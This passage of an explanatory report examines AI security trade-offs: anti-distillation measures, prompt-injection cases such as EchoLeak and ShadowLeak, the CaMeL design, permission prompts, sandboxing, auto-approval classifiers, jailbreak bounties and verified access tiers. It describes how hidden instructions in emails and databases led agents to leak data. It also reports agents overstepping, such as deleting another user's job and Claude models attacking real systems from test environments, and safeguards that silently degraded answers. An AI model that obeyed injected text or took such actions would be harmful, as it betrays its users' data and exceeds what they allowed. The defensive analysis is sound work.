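A provider can also try to identify the distillers. After the campaigns it reported in February, Anthropic strengthened its checks on educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes most often used to open fraudulent accounts. The extra checks also affect honest students, researchers and founders. Anthropic also began to look for connections between accounts and share warning signs with other companies.

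By October, Anthropic had estimated in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) that new measures cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 per cent. The measures included restrictions on encrypted reasoning, filters that recognise attempts to extract it, and faster bans. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that Anthropic sometimes banned accounts within two hours of the start of a campaign.

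KultureGeek also points out that the estimate comes from Anthropic's own measurements, has not been independently audited, and covers only Anthropic's platform. Distillers may have moved to other platforms. IBTimes UK cites anonymous claims that Chinese companies turned to OpenAI after Anthropic tightened its defences. If so, the industry-wide reduction could be much smaller.

Anthropic's filters wrongly block fewer than one in a thousand requests, according to the company's figure in The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Even at that low rate, a customer who sends 100,000 legitimate requests could have nearly 100 blocked. Since 24 September, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that its filters block before the model answers. This makes repeated attacks more expensive, but honest customers may also have to pay for requests blocked by mistake.

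### Text altered to be poor training data

Some researchers want to keep showing the reasoning but make it less useful for training a student model. *Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) proposes a method in which the teacher still chooses among plausible next words, but favours those that are expected to do the most harm to a student's training. A small model stands in for the student to estimate that harm. In the paper's tests, students learned much less from the altered text than from ordinary text by a teacher that performed equally well.

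Javaheri and colleagues tested three strengths of this method, which reduced the teacher's accuracy by 10, 30 and 86 per cent. A teacher that would normally solve 80 problems out of 100 would solve 72, 56 or about 11. After reinforcement learning, students trained at the two lower strengths did almost as well as one trained on unaltered text. The student trained at the highest strength remained worse, but only because its teacher had become so inaccurate. Even the mildest version would probably deprive honest users of too many correct answers to be worth using.

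A model's reasoning can become harder to read even when its answer is right. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) found that the anti-distillation method sometimes made a model switch to another language partway through reasoning about an English question. A user who cannot read that language loses part of the explanation, and a test that checks only final answers would miss the problem.

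*Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) describes a method that rewrites a model's reasoning trace after it is generated. The researchers noticed that models often produce self-talk that gives readers very little information but strongly affects the training of student models that learn from the traces. The rewritten traces are meant to keep the information that is useful to people, and students with up to 32 billion parameters learned less from them. This could be a much better trade-off for users, but Javaheri and colleagues knew of no earlier study that had continued a student's training with reinforcement learning, so the advantage may not last.

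Rewriting could also help prove that copying took place. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) explores watermarks, patterns in the text that leave a detectable mark on a student model trained on it. A reliable watermark would provide some of the evidence missing from the current accusations. Most earlier watermarks raise too many false alarms, so a company accused of copying could plausibly claim that the accusation was another one.

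According to WinBuzzer (2026), the original safeguards in Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 could degrade or alter answers to suspected distillation requests without notifying users. Anthropic's announcement describes the safeguards as aimed at the development of frontier language models, so their exact target is unclear. A researcher who received a poor answer could not tell whether the question was too hard for the model or a safeguard had interfered.

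In June 2026, Anthropic apologised for making "the wrong trade-off". It said that an older model, Opus 4.8, would answer flagged requests and that users would see a notice each time. Honest users still get a weaker model when the filter makes a mistake, but they can rephrase the request or ask elsewhere. Distillers see the same notice, so they also know which requests the filter has caught.

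## AI agents that read untrusted text and ask for permission

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a mailbox or a bank account, which it operates by writing commands that other software carries out. The shopkeeper could ask one to go through her suppliers' emails, pay the invoices that match her orders and reply to the rest. An agent can act on its own mistakes, whereas a wrong answer about the price before tax does no harm until the shopkeeper uses it.

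The agent's usefulness depends on its access. If it can read only the emails the shopkeeper pastes in, it saves her a little reading. With access to the whole mailbox it can find the original orders, and with permission to pay and send replies it can finish the job. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) describes a similar hypothetical agent, Email-Bot, which must read new messages from anyone, search old ones and send replies to be of much value. But this access is also useful to anyone who can influence the agent, and a stranger who knows the shopkeeper's email address can send it something to read.

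### Why a model cannot reliably tell instructions from data

Prompt injection is possible because the user's request and any emails or web pages the agent fetches reach the model as one stream of text. Developers can put markers around an email and train the model to ignore instructions between them, but the model learns to do this from examples and sometimes fails.

In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) explains that he named prompt injection after SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form meant for data. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but nobody has found an equally reliable way to separate instructions from data inside a language model.

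Training, filters and markers can all make prompt injection less likely to succeed. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* that these defences generally depend on learned behaviour and so offer no hard guarantee. Willison considers blocking 99 per cent of attacks a failure in security, because attackers look for the remaining 1 per cent. An attacker who sends 1,000 malicious emails to a system with such a filter can expect about ten to work.

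Ordinary access controls don't solve the problem either. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without showing which actions anyone has authorised. The shopkeeper's agent uses the same password whether it forwards the customer list for her or for a stranger.

### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers questions using an organisation's emails and documents. The security company Aim Security found a flaw in it, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), that let an outsider steal this data by sending an email. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the email entered the organisation like any other, and Copilot retrieved it while collecting material for an answer. Copilot then followed the instructions in the email, retrieved other data from the organisation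 and encoded it in an outgoing request that the attacker could observe.

The case study *EchoLeak* (2025) describes what its subtitle calls the first real-world "zero-click" prompt injection exploit in a production system. The attacker needed no account, and the victim did not have to click on anything. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. The case study shows that the attack was possible, but Microsoft knew of no attack on customers and fixed the flaw in its own service.

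Researchers demonstrated a similar attack, ShadowLeak, on ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when it was connected to Gmail. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages, add data from them to a web address, and visit that address. The visit came from OpenAI's servers, so a company monitoring its employees' computers might not have detected it. The researchers reported the flaw in June 2025, and it was gone by early August.

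Copilot was designed to read incoming email, search the organisation's data and make outgoing requests. Removing any one of these abilities would have prevented the theft but also made Copilot less useful.

### Three dangerous ingredients and the Rule of Two

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) explains that such thefts are possible when an agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The attacker needs private data to steal and untrusted content to carry the instructions. An agent that reads the shopkeeper's orders and strangers' emails but cannot send anything cannot pass her customer list to a stranger, though it may still give her a misleading summary. Designers can easily overlook a way to send data out. As ShadowLeak shows, an agent that can open web pages can send data without sending any email.

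Meta turned a similar list into a rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should be able to do no more than two of three things in one session: process untrustworthy inputs, access sensitive systems or private data, and change things or communicate externally. According to the passage Willison quotes, if a task needs all three, the agent requires supervision, such as human approval. Meta's third item is broader than Willison's third ingredient because it includes actions such as deleting files or paying an invoice.

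The diagram that accompanies the rule, reproduced in Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), goes too far in labelling every combination of two properties "Safe". An agent with no private data that reads strangers' web pages and posts on the shop's public account could still publish a false announcement that the shop is closing. The rule's text makes the narrower claim that following it avoids the most serious consequences, which is easier to defend.

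The rule is most restrictive where an agent would be most useful. The shopkeeper's invoice agent has to read suppliers' emails, see her orders and make payments, so it has all three properties and needs supervision. She can approve each payment herself, or the designer can restrict how information from the emails affects what the agent does.

### How CaMeL handles one email

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system that restricts the flow of information. CaMeL builds on Willison's earlier proposal to divide the work between two models, so that the one with tools never reads untrusted text and the one that reads it has no tools.

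Willison explains the system with a user who asks it to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

1. The planning model sees the user's request and descriptions of the available tools, but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, asks the second model to find Bob's address in it, and sends the reminder to that address.
2. An interpreter, a conventional program that carries out the plan line by line, fetches the email, stores it and records where it came from.
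3. The second model reads the email and returns an answer, which must have the form of an email address.
4. The interpreter records that this address came from the email, so it trusts the address no more than it trusts the email.
5. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the rule for sending email, which requires a trusted recipient. If the user has already approved the address, the reminder goes out. If not, the system can ask her.

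Suppose a stranger wrote the last email and included an instruction to forward the whole mailbox to him. The instruction has no effect, because the second model has no tool for forwarding mail and the plan contains no such step. The stranger could instead claim that his address is Bob's. Willison's original proposal would then send the reminder to the stranger, as Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out. CaMeL catches the false address in step 5, but if the system asks the user about it, she still has to notice that it is wrong.

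The interpreter can also record who may read each piece of data. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, describe the rule for combining such records. If Ann, Bob and Cat may read one document, and Bob, Cat and Dan may read another, only Bob and Cat may receive a summary of both:

{Ann, Bob, Cat} ∩ {Bob, Cat, Dan} = {Bob, Cat}

A simple permission to send email does not distinguish legitimate messages from ones that leak data. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) notes that an injected instruction can make an agent with this permission put sensitive data in a plausible message. CaMeL checks each message's contents and recipients.

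The design may also help privacy. Reading an email is easier than writing a plan, so the second model can be smaller and could run on the user's computer. The company that provides the planning model would then never see the user's emails.

### Tasks completed with and without CaMeL

Researchers often test such defences on *AgentDojo*, which has 97 realistic tasks, such as managing email or booking travel, and 629 security test cases. The CaMeL paper claimed to have effectively solved this benchmark. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) also credits CaMeL with stopping nearly all the attacks while keeping task performance comparable.

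Tests in 2026 found a much larger drop in completed tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), CaMeL let none of the 629 attacks through but completed only 29 of the 97 tasks when there was no attack. *AgentSys* (2026) tested CaMeL with GPT-4o-mini, a small model. No attack succeeded, and CaMeL completed about 30 per cent of the tasks, less than half the rate of the same model without a defence. Each paper presents a rival system that looks better if CaMeL does badly. *SecureClaw* also had to adapt CaMeL's released code to its own test setup, which could have lowered the score.

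*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) also tested a rival system, CaMeL, but ran it both with and without its security rules. On 21 tasks in the workplace chat program Slack, CaMeL with newer models completed 13 to 17 without the rules and only 4 to 6 with them. In this test, the checks before each action caused most of the loss in completed tasks.

Dividing the work between two models also reduces the share of tasks that agents complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the CaMeL paper, ran CaMeL without any security rules on 112 professional tasks that several agents carried out together. The completion rate fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. For the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, it fell by an average of 13.4 points, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

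The benefit of CaMeL also depends on the model. Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo for several agents and found that 36.1 per cent of attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 without CaMeL and 0.5 per cent with it. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so on this benchmark CaMeL offers that model no security benefit to offset its drawbacks. But the attacks were fixed in advance, and they warn that stronger attacks have succeeded against every leading model in other tests.

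Zhou and colleagues simulated the worst case by forcing the part of their system that reads untrusted text to carry out any instruction it found there. Without security rules, up to 42 per cent of the attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With the rules, none did, but Claude Opus 4.8 completed 312 of 735 tasks instead of 557. An organisation that expects a determined attacker might accept that loss, while one that handles nothing confidential probably would not.

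### Tasks that cannot follow a fixed plan

CaMeL's planning model must write its program before the system reads the email. The program can include alternatives, such as one reply if a supplier accepts an offer and another if it declines, but the email cannot add steps. If the shopkeeper says "do everything on the list in my accountant's email", the planning model cannot determine which steps to include. Kolluri and colleagues study another system, FIDES, which lets the agent read the text and change its plan but then restricts its actions.

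One AgentDojo task asks the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that when CaMeL ran without its security rules, the planning model handled this by writing a program with a branch for every tool and letting the file determine which ones to use. This made the agent more useful but let an attacker's instructions through in two trials. Recording where the instructions came from cannot fully solve this problem, because the user asked the agent to obey the file. The paper notes that four independent systems failed on much the same few cases, and concludes that these cases may mark a limit of the whole approach.

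Planning ahead is also difficult for agents that click and type on a screen, since the plan has to allow for whatever might appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), an adapted version of CaMeL wrote plans that averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about 5 on AgentDojo. A user could read the three-step plan for Bob's reminder and understand what the system would do. The computer-use plans averaged 213 lines of code, with about 40 points where the program could branch, so few users would learn much by inspecting them.

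CaMeL's guarantee can also fail when agents pass work to one another. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a group of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, to send a coworker a summary of job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the details to an outside address. The first two agents handled the text as untrusted. But the first agent then included the summary in its request to the third, which treated the request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to both the coworker and the outside address. The researchers fixed this by making agents send instructions and untrusted data separately. No attack succeeded against the new version, but it lowered the share of tasks completed by a further 3.2 percentage points on average.

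AgentDojo may still make defences look better than they are. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested five defences on more open-ended tasks. The best of them, Meta SecAlign, completed about 80 per cent of AgentDojo's tasks under attack but only 53.4 per cent of the new ones. The share of successful attacks rose from 1.9 to 9.0 per cent.

Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that such comparisons also underrate strict defences. The tests count an action that breaks a rule as a failure, but they let an undefended agent do anything without asking. A cautious company would make that agent ask a person before every important action, so Kolluri and colleagues also count how often a person must approve an action. On AgentDojo, a basic version of such rules cut the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss in completed tasks, because the system asked only about actions it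 could not show to be safe.

### What people do with permission prompts

An agent can ask the user about tasks that no rule can judge, but this works only if the user reads and understands the question. Earlier evidence from Android phones, which used to list an app's permissions before installing it, is discouraging. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) surveyed 308 users online and observed 25 in a laboratory. In each group, 17 per cent paid attention to the permissions while installing an app. Only 3 per cent of the online respondents correctly answered all three questions about what permissions meant.

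Coding agents ask for permission more often, and about things that are harder to understand. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked by default before running most commands or changing files. Zhou and colleagues give an example of a one-line command that such a prompt might show. It changes to a folder six levels deep, edits a time limit in a settings file, runs a set of tests and saves the results in a dated log. A programmer has to read the whole line to be sure that it does nothing else.

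Anthropic has published figures on how people respond to permission prompts, all from its own data. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 per cent of prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97 per cent. Most requests are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. But people also look for ways to avoid the prompts, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, much as flair's developers turned off PyTorch's restricted loader.

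Anthropic also commissioned an experiment that gives better evidence of inattention. A research company gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and replaced one ordinary prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, as one would expect if people gradually stop reading the prompts.

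The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer who might delete a week's work. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. The exact rate may not apply to ordinary users, but the result is poor enough that relying on approval alone would be risky.

Asking fewer and better questions might help. If an email from her accountant lists ten payments, the agent could ask the shopkeeper to approve each one. Prudentia, an agent developed by Kolluri and colleagues, can instead ask her to confirm that the email is trustworthy, then make all ten payments without asking again. It reduced interventions by a factor of up to 1.9 compared with FIDES. But if the email contains a false account number, confirming it approves the fraudulent payment along with the other nine, and she never sees the separate request that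 might have made her suspicious.

Users seem to think harder about larger decisions. According to Anthropic, they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, but many probably do so because they want the work done differently, not because they have noticed a danger.

### Sandboxing

A sandbox limits what an agent can reach, so the agent doesn't have to ask permission for every action within those limits. Claude Code's sandbox restricts which files commands can read or change and which servers they can contact. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why both restrictions are necessary. An agent under an attacker's influence could send out the user's secret keys if it had open network access. Even with the network restricted, an agent with access to all files could change the system to escape the sandbox and reach the network.

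In Anthropic's internal use, sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84 per cent. Anthropic did not report whether people paid more attention to the remaining prompts. The web version of Claude Code keeps passwords for code repositories outside the sandbox. A separate program checks each request, for example to make sure that the agent is changing only the permitted branch of the code, and then adds the password. The agent can therefore save its work without ever having the password, which is a practical use of least privilege.

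A sandbox does not check what an agent does within the sandbox's limits. If the shopkeeper's agent may contact her bank, the sandbox cannot distinguish a fraudulent payment from a correct one. Anthropic warns in its documentation that data can still leak from a sandbox with any network access, and that an agent can damage a project it has permission to edit. In the simplest version, the limits apply only to typed commands and the programs they start, so some of Claude Code's other tools still run outside them, according to Anthropic.

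InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic revised its designs for containing Claude after failures that included leaks through permitted network routes. The company still prefers fixed limits to relying only on prompts or the model's own safeguards. In 2026, Claude models also attacked real computer systems from misconfigured test environments, which is another reason to block network access by default and open only the routes a task needs.

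These limits also take work to set up and maintain. Every new tool needs its own configuration, and a task that requires a new server stops until someone permits that server. Anthropic therefore calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance.

### Automatic approval

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most permission prompts with a second language model, the classifier, that decides whether each action is safe and within the user's request. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October Anthropic announced plans to extend it to most Claude apps.

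Claude Code can read files and edit those within the current project without a check by the classifier. Such edits are exempt because the user can usually undo them. The classifier checks most other actions, including commands and visits to web pages. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the text that the agent has read. If a web page contains an instruction to send a file of passwords to a certain address, the classifier receives only an attempt to upload passwords that the user never asked the agent to share.

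In auto mode, as in CaMeL, the component that authorises an action doesn't read the attacker's text. But the agent does read it and can change its plans, so auto mode can handle open-ended tasks but gives a weaker guarantee. Auto mode also guards against mistakes that involve no attacker. In one incident at Anthropic, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent found the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though that job could have belonged to someone else. CaMeL treats its planning model as trusted, so it is not designed to prevent a well-meant but careless plan.

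The classifier works in two stages. The first quickly blocks anything that looks suspicious, and the second reconsiders those cases more carefully. Anthropic measured the trade-off on its own data:

| | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real actions) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real actions that went too far but were allowed (52 cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data that were allowed (1,000 cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

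The second stage reduces false positives from about 850 to 40 per 10,000 harmless actions, but it also lets more dangerous actions through. Even at this lower rate of 0.4 per cent, a task of 200 harmless actions has a 55 per cent chance of at least one wrongful block, if the chance is independent for each action. To make this tolerable, Anthropic lets the agent look for another way to continue and prompts the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

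The 17 per cent figure comes from 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 per cent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to, for example because she had approved something similar earlier. Anthropic says that auto mode is much safer than turning off all checks, but arguably less safe than reviewing every action carefully.

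Few people appear to review that carefully. In the experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands the testers saw. It blocked 800 that they had approved and allowed only 6 that they had caught. This is strong evidence that auto mode recognises obvious dangers better than a tired reviewer, but weaker evidence about actions whose danger depends on what the user meant.

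Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 per cent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with auto mode. This comparison is weaker because people chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work, and because another model classified the harm.

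Outside testers have produced less consistent results. Apollo Research, working with Anthropic, wrote attacks to find the classifier's weaknesses. The classifier missed 12 per cent of them at first and 7 per cent after Anthropic improved it. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic also commissioned, made 720 attempts at prompt injection against Claude models with auto mode, and none succeeded. However, only 0.09 per cent of attempts succeeded even with permission checks turned off, so the models' own resistance explains nearly all of that result.

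An independent test was much less favourable. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that auto mode missed 81 per cent of risky actions across 128 scenarios about managing computer systems. The scenarios were deliberately ambiguous, so the figure does not estimate how often auto mode fails in ordinary use. Many of the misses were edits to project files, which Anthropic exempts from the classifier's checks because users can undo them. However, some project files control live systems, and undoing an edit may not undo what the system has already done.

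### Asking, sandboxing and automatic approval compared

The three approaches make different kinds of mistakes, and different people decide what the agent may do. Apart from the independent test of auto mode, the figures all come from Anthropic:

| Approach | Interruptions | Errors | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking | A prompt for most commands and changes | Testers approved 86% of clearly dangerous commands | The user, each time |
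| Sandboxing | 84% fewer prompts | Harmful actions within the limits go ahead | Whoever sets the limits, in advance |
| Automatic approval | 0.4% of harmless actions blocked, usually without a prompt | Missed 11% of the same dangerous commands, 17% of real actions that went too far, and 81% of risky actions in the independent test | A classifier, using rules from Anthropic and from the user or employer |

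A user who approves a harmful command has at least had a chance to see it first. With auto mode, she may learn about the command only afterward, and she has to rely on a company that benefits when people let its agents work for longer. Users and employers can add their own rules, including absolute bans, but the default rules will apply in most cases for anyone who never opens the settings.

The approaches can also protect against one another's errors. When Anthropic introduced auto mode in *Auto mode for Claude Code*, it still recommended using the mode in an isolated environment, where a mistake by the classifier can do less damage. For important changes to live systems, the company continues to recommend that people review the agent's actions themselves.

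The shopkeeper could reasonably let the agent pay known suppliers up to the amount of the order and ask her only about new account numbers. She would then see perhaps one prompt a week instead of dozens a day. But even early in a session, the paid testers missed about 83 per cent of the dangerous commands, so making prompts rare may not be enough. The prompt could instead require her to type the account number from an earlier invoice, which takes longer but stops her from clicking "approve" without looking.

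## Filters against misuse and access for verified users

The shopkeeper is the victim of a prompt injection attack on her agent, but a user can also be the attacker, such as someone who asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent. Developers train their models to refuse such requests, but some users look for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get the model to answer anyway. A developer can therefore add a separate filter. The filter has to examine everyone's requests, because the developer doesn't know which users are dishonest, and it may mistakenly block harmless requests from a chemistry student or a nurse.

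### How the filters work

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the filters of that name that Anthropic uses. An input classifier checks the request. An output classifier checks the answer as the model writes it, estimating after each token how likely the complete answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer, even in mid-sentence. Checking only finished answers would be simpler, but users would have to wait for the whole answer before seeing any of it.

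Both classifiers are language models trained on artificial examples. The developers write a constitution that lists in plain language what to block (such as help with purifying restricted chemicals) and what to allow (such as high-school chemistry). Another model writes examples of both kinds, and software translates and rephrases them for variety. Including the permitted topics made the classifiers over 40 per cent better at catching attacks, probably because a filter that recognises harmless chemistry can be stricter about the rest without blocking too many honest users.

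A stricter threshold makes the filter miss less misuse but refuse more harmless requests. Anthropic set a very strict threshold for an early prototype, then offered outsiders up to $15,000 to get past the filter. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, and about 183 took an active part. They spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get detailed answers to ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Nobody found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked for all ten. But the prototype also refused about 44 per cent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which made it unusable as a product.

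A later version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more practical. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts from 86 per cent to less than 5 per cent. They increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent and the share of conversations refused by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals was measured on a sample of 5,000 conversations, so it represents about 19 extra refusals, and the true increase could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

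The 5 per cent figure is harder to interpret because people who study a particular filter may do better than a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic later had outsiders attack a system of this kind, and they did do better, finding four universal jailbreaks. They reported spending an average of 27 hours on each.

### How the 2026 version reduced the costs

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, first replaced the system's two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. This made the filter harder to evade but increased the compute it needed. They then put a classifier that uses less compute in front of it, which passes on only suspicious exchanges for a second check, much as in Claude Code's auto mode.

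Finally, they replaced the lightweight classifier with a linear probe. This is a weighted sum like the lending model, but its features are the language model's internal numbers instead of income and savings. The language model already calculates those numbers, so the probe adds almost no computation. For one open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier. In training, they averaged the probe's score over 16 tokens so that a single alarming word would not trigger it.

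In the final system, the probe sends about 5.5 per cent of traffic to the second stage, which combines the probe's score with that of a separate classifier. These are the results for each version:

| System | Computing cost of the filter (first system = 100) | Serious weaknesses found per million attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 19 | 0.073% |
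| One classifier for question and answer together | 150 | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cheap classifier, then expensive one | 28 | 9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 5 | 0.050% |

On a like-for-like comparison, refusals fell by about a third, from 0.073 per cent in Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older system to 0.05 per cent in the final one. They compare the 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent from 2025, which suggests a reduction of almost nine-tenths. The final system refused slightly more than the two intermediate ones. The saving in computation is much larger than the drop in refusals, and it matters for users because a filter that needs a lot of computation makes the whole service slower or more expensive.

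The security result is encouraging but less certain than it looks in the table. The last figure represents one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts. At the first system's rate, the testers would have found three or four, so luck could explain much of the difference. The testers found no universal jailbreak for the final system in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts from outside the bounty programme did find some for the system in the third row, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

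### Ten harmful requests in a million

Like the scanners for malicious model files, even a very accurate filter will mostly raise false alarms if real attacks are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful, and that a filter catches 95 per cent of these and wrongly blocks 0.5 per cent of the rest:

10 × 0.95 = 9.5 harmful requests blocked

999,990 × 0.005 ≈ 5,000 honest requests blocked

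Only about one blocked request in 527 is harmful. If the developer cuts the false positive rate to 0.05 per cent, the filter blocks about 500 legitimate requests, and one blocked request in 54 is harmful. The false positive rate would have to be about one in 105,000 for half of the blocked requests to be harmful.

A block is therefore very weak evidence against the person who sent the request. If the company automatically banned everyone the filter blocked, it would ban dozens or hundreds of honest customers for each attacker. The company has to respond mildly to a single block, for example by passing the request to a less capable model, and take harsher measures only when it has other evidence.

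Whether the blocks are worthwhile depends on how bad the misuse is. If each mistake takes five minutes of an honest user's time, 5,000 mistakes take about 417 hours, or 44 hours for every harmful request stopped. At the lower rate, the loss is about 4.4 hours per harmful request. Either is a small loss if the request could have helped someone to kill thousands of people, but 44 hours is a lot to lose to prevent an insult. This is a reason to limit strict filters to a few severe dangers rather than extend them to everything a company would prefer its model not say.

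Rare misuse also makes the 95 per cent catch rate hard to check. A developer can estimate false positives from a few thousand ordinary conversations, but a sample of that size would probably contain no harmful requests. The developer therefore has to estimate the catch rate from staged attacks, and real attackers may behave differently. Attackers can also try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 attempts.

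### People whose work resembles misuse

The calculation assumes that every honest request is equally likely to be blocked, but a filter for chemical weapons will rarely block someone planning a holiday. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests come from research chemists, and the filter wrongly blocks 26 per cent of those and nothing else. The average rate is then 0.26 per cent, which looks tolerable to most users but not to the chemists, who made all 2,600 of the blocked requests.

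The 26 per cent figure was measured on exam questions, not on requests from working chemists. Sharma and colleagues found that their classifiers wrongly flagged 26.05 per cent of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a graduate-level test, but only 1.5 per cent of those in MMLU, a broader and easier exam. In 1,000 harmless chemistry conversations with real users, the model itself refused 3.6 per cent and the classifiers blocked another 3.4 per cent. The classifiers' addition was about nine times the increase for general traffic. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes, which suggests that some mistakes come from limited ability in chemistry. In the 2026 tests, the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. The final system's low average may therefore hide a higher error rate for scientists.

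Better understanding cannot remove all of these blocks, because some legitimate research requires dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) cites live vaccines, for which scientists have to grow the pathogen, and the blood-pressure drug captopril, whose development began with toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology blocked, including requests that were very probably harmless. It knew this would frustrate biologists but wanted to give everyone else the model sooner. Blocked requests went to a less capable Claude model.

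According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, the safeguards were triggered in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. In August, a rewritten constitution cut the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85 per cent. This mostly benefited students, clinicians and people with everyday health questions. Professional biologists gained little because virology, toxicology and molecular design remained blocked.

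Security researchers have a similar problem, since they look for the same flaws as attackers. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many researchers met high refusal rates across the leading models, but gives no numbers. Anthropic's figures for cybersecurity are mostly relative. Fable 5.1, released in September, interrupted Claude Code users about 60 per cent less often than Fable 5 did, and Fable 5.2, released in November, cut cybersecurity blocks by about another 60 per cent, according to Help Net Security. If the two figures are comparable, about 16 interruptions remain for every 100 under Fable 5. Neither figure shows how often security researchers still get blocked.

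Part of the first reduction came from a change in the rules. In June, researchers at Amazon bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. According to Anthropic, this led to a US export control directive three days after the model's release. By September, Anthropic allowed Fable 5.1 to find vulnerabilities, though not to develop exploits for them. Blocking a request to find vulnerabilities therefore became a false positive. A false positive rate can fall because the filter has become more accurate or because the developer now accepts a risk it used to refuse.

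### One model with two sets of safeguards

A developer can verify who its users are and apply different safeguards to different groups. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced the same model under two names. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone but redirects requests involving penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system), exploit development and research biology to older Opus models. Mythos 5.1 has looser safeguards in those fields, and Anthropic initially offered it only to vetted American organisations.

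Verifying users reduces false positives where they are most common. Suppose 4,000 of the 5,000 legitimate requests blocked in the earlier example come from security professionals. If the company verifies half of them and stops blocking their legitimate work, it prevents about 2,000 mistakes without loosening the filter for anyone else.

OpenAI took a similar approach with GPT-6 Astra, its first model with what it calls critical cybersecurity capability. Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that customers in Daybreak, OpenAI's access programme for security work, got the model on 3 September, ahead of a wider release. By December, other customers could use Astra, but with standard safeguards. Daybreak has two levels, Blue for defensive work and Red for authorised attacks, and only Red reduces Astra's refusals. OpenAI says it is working on extending this to Blue.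 The newer GPT-6.2 Astra also limits reduced refusals to Red.

At the start of December 2026, the two companies offered these levels of access for cybersecurity:

| Level | Who can apply | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
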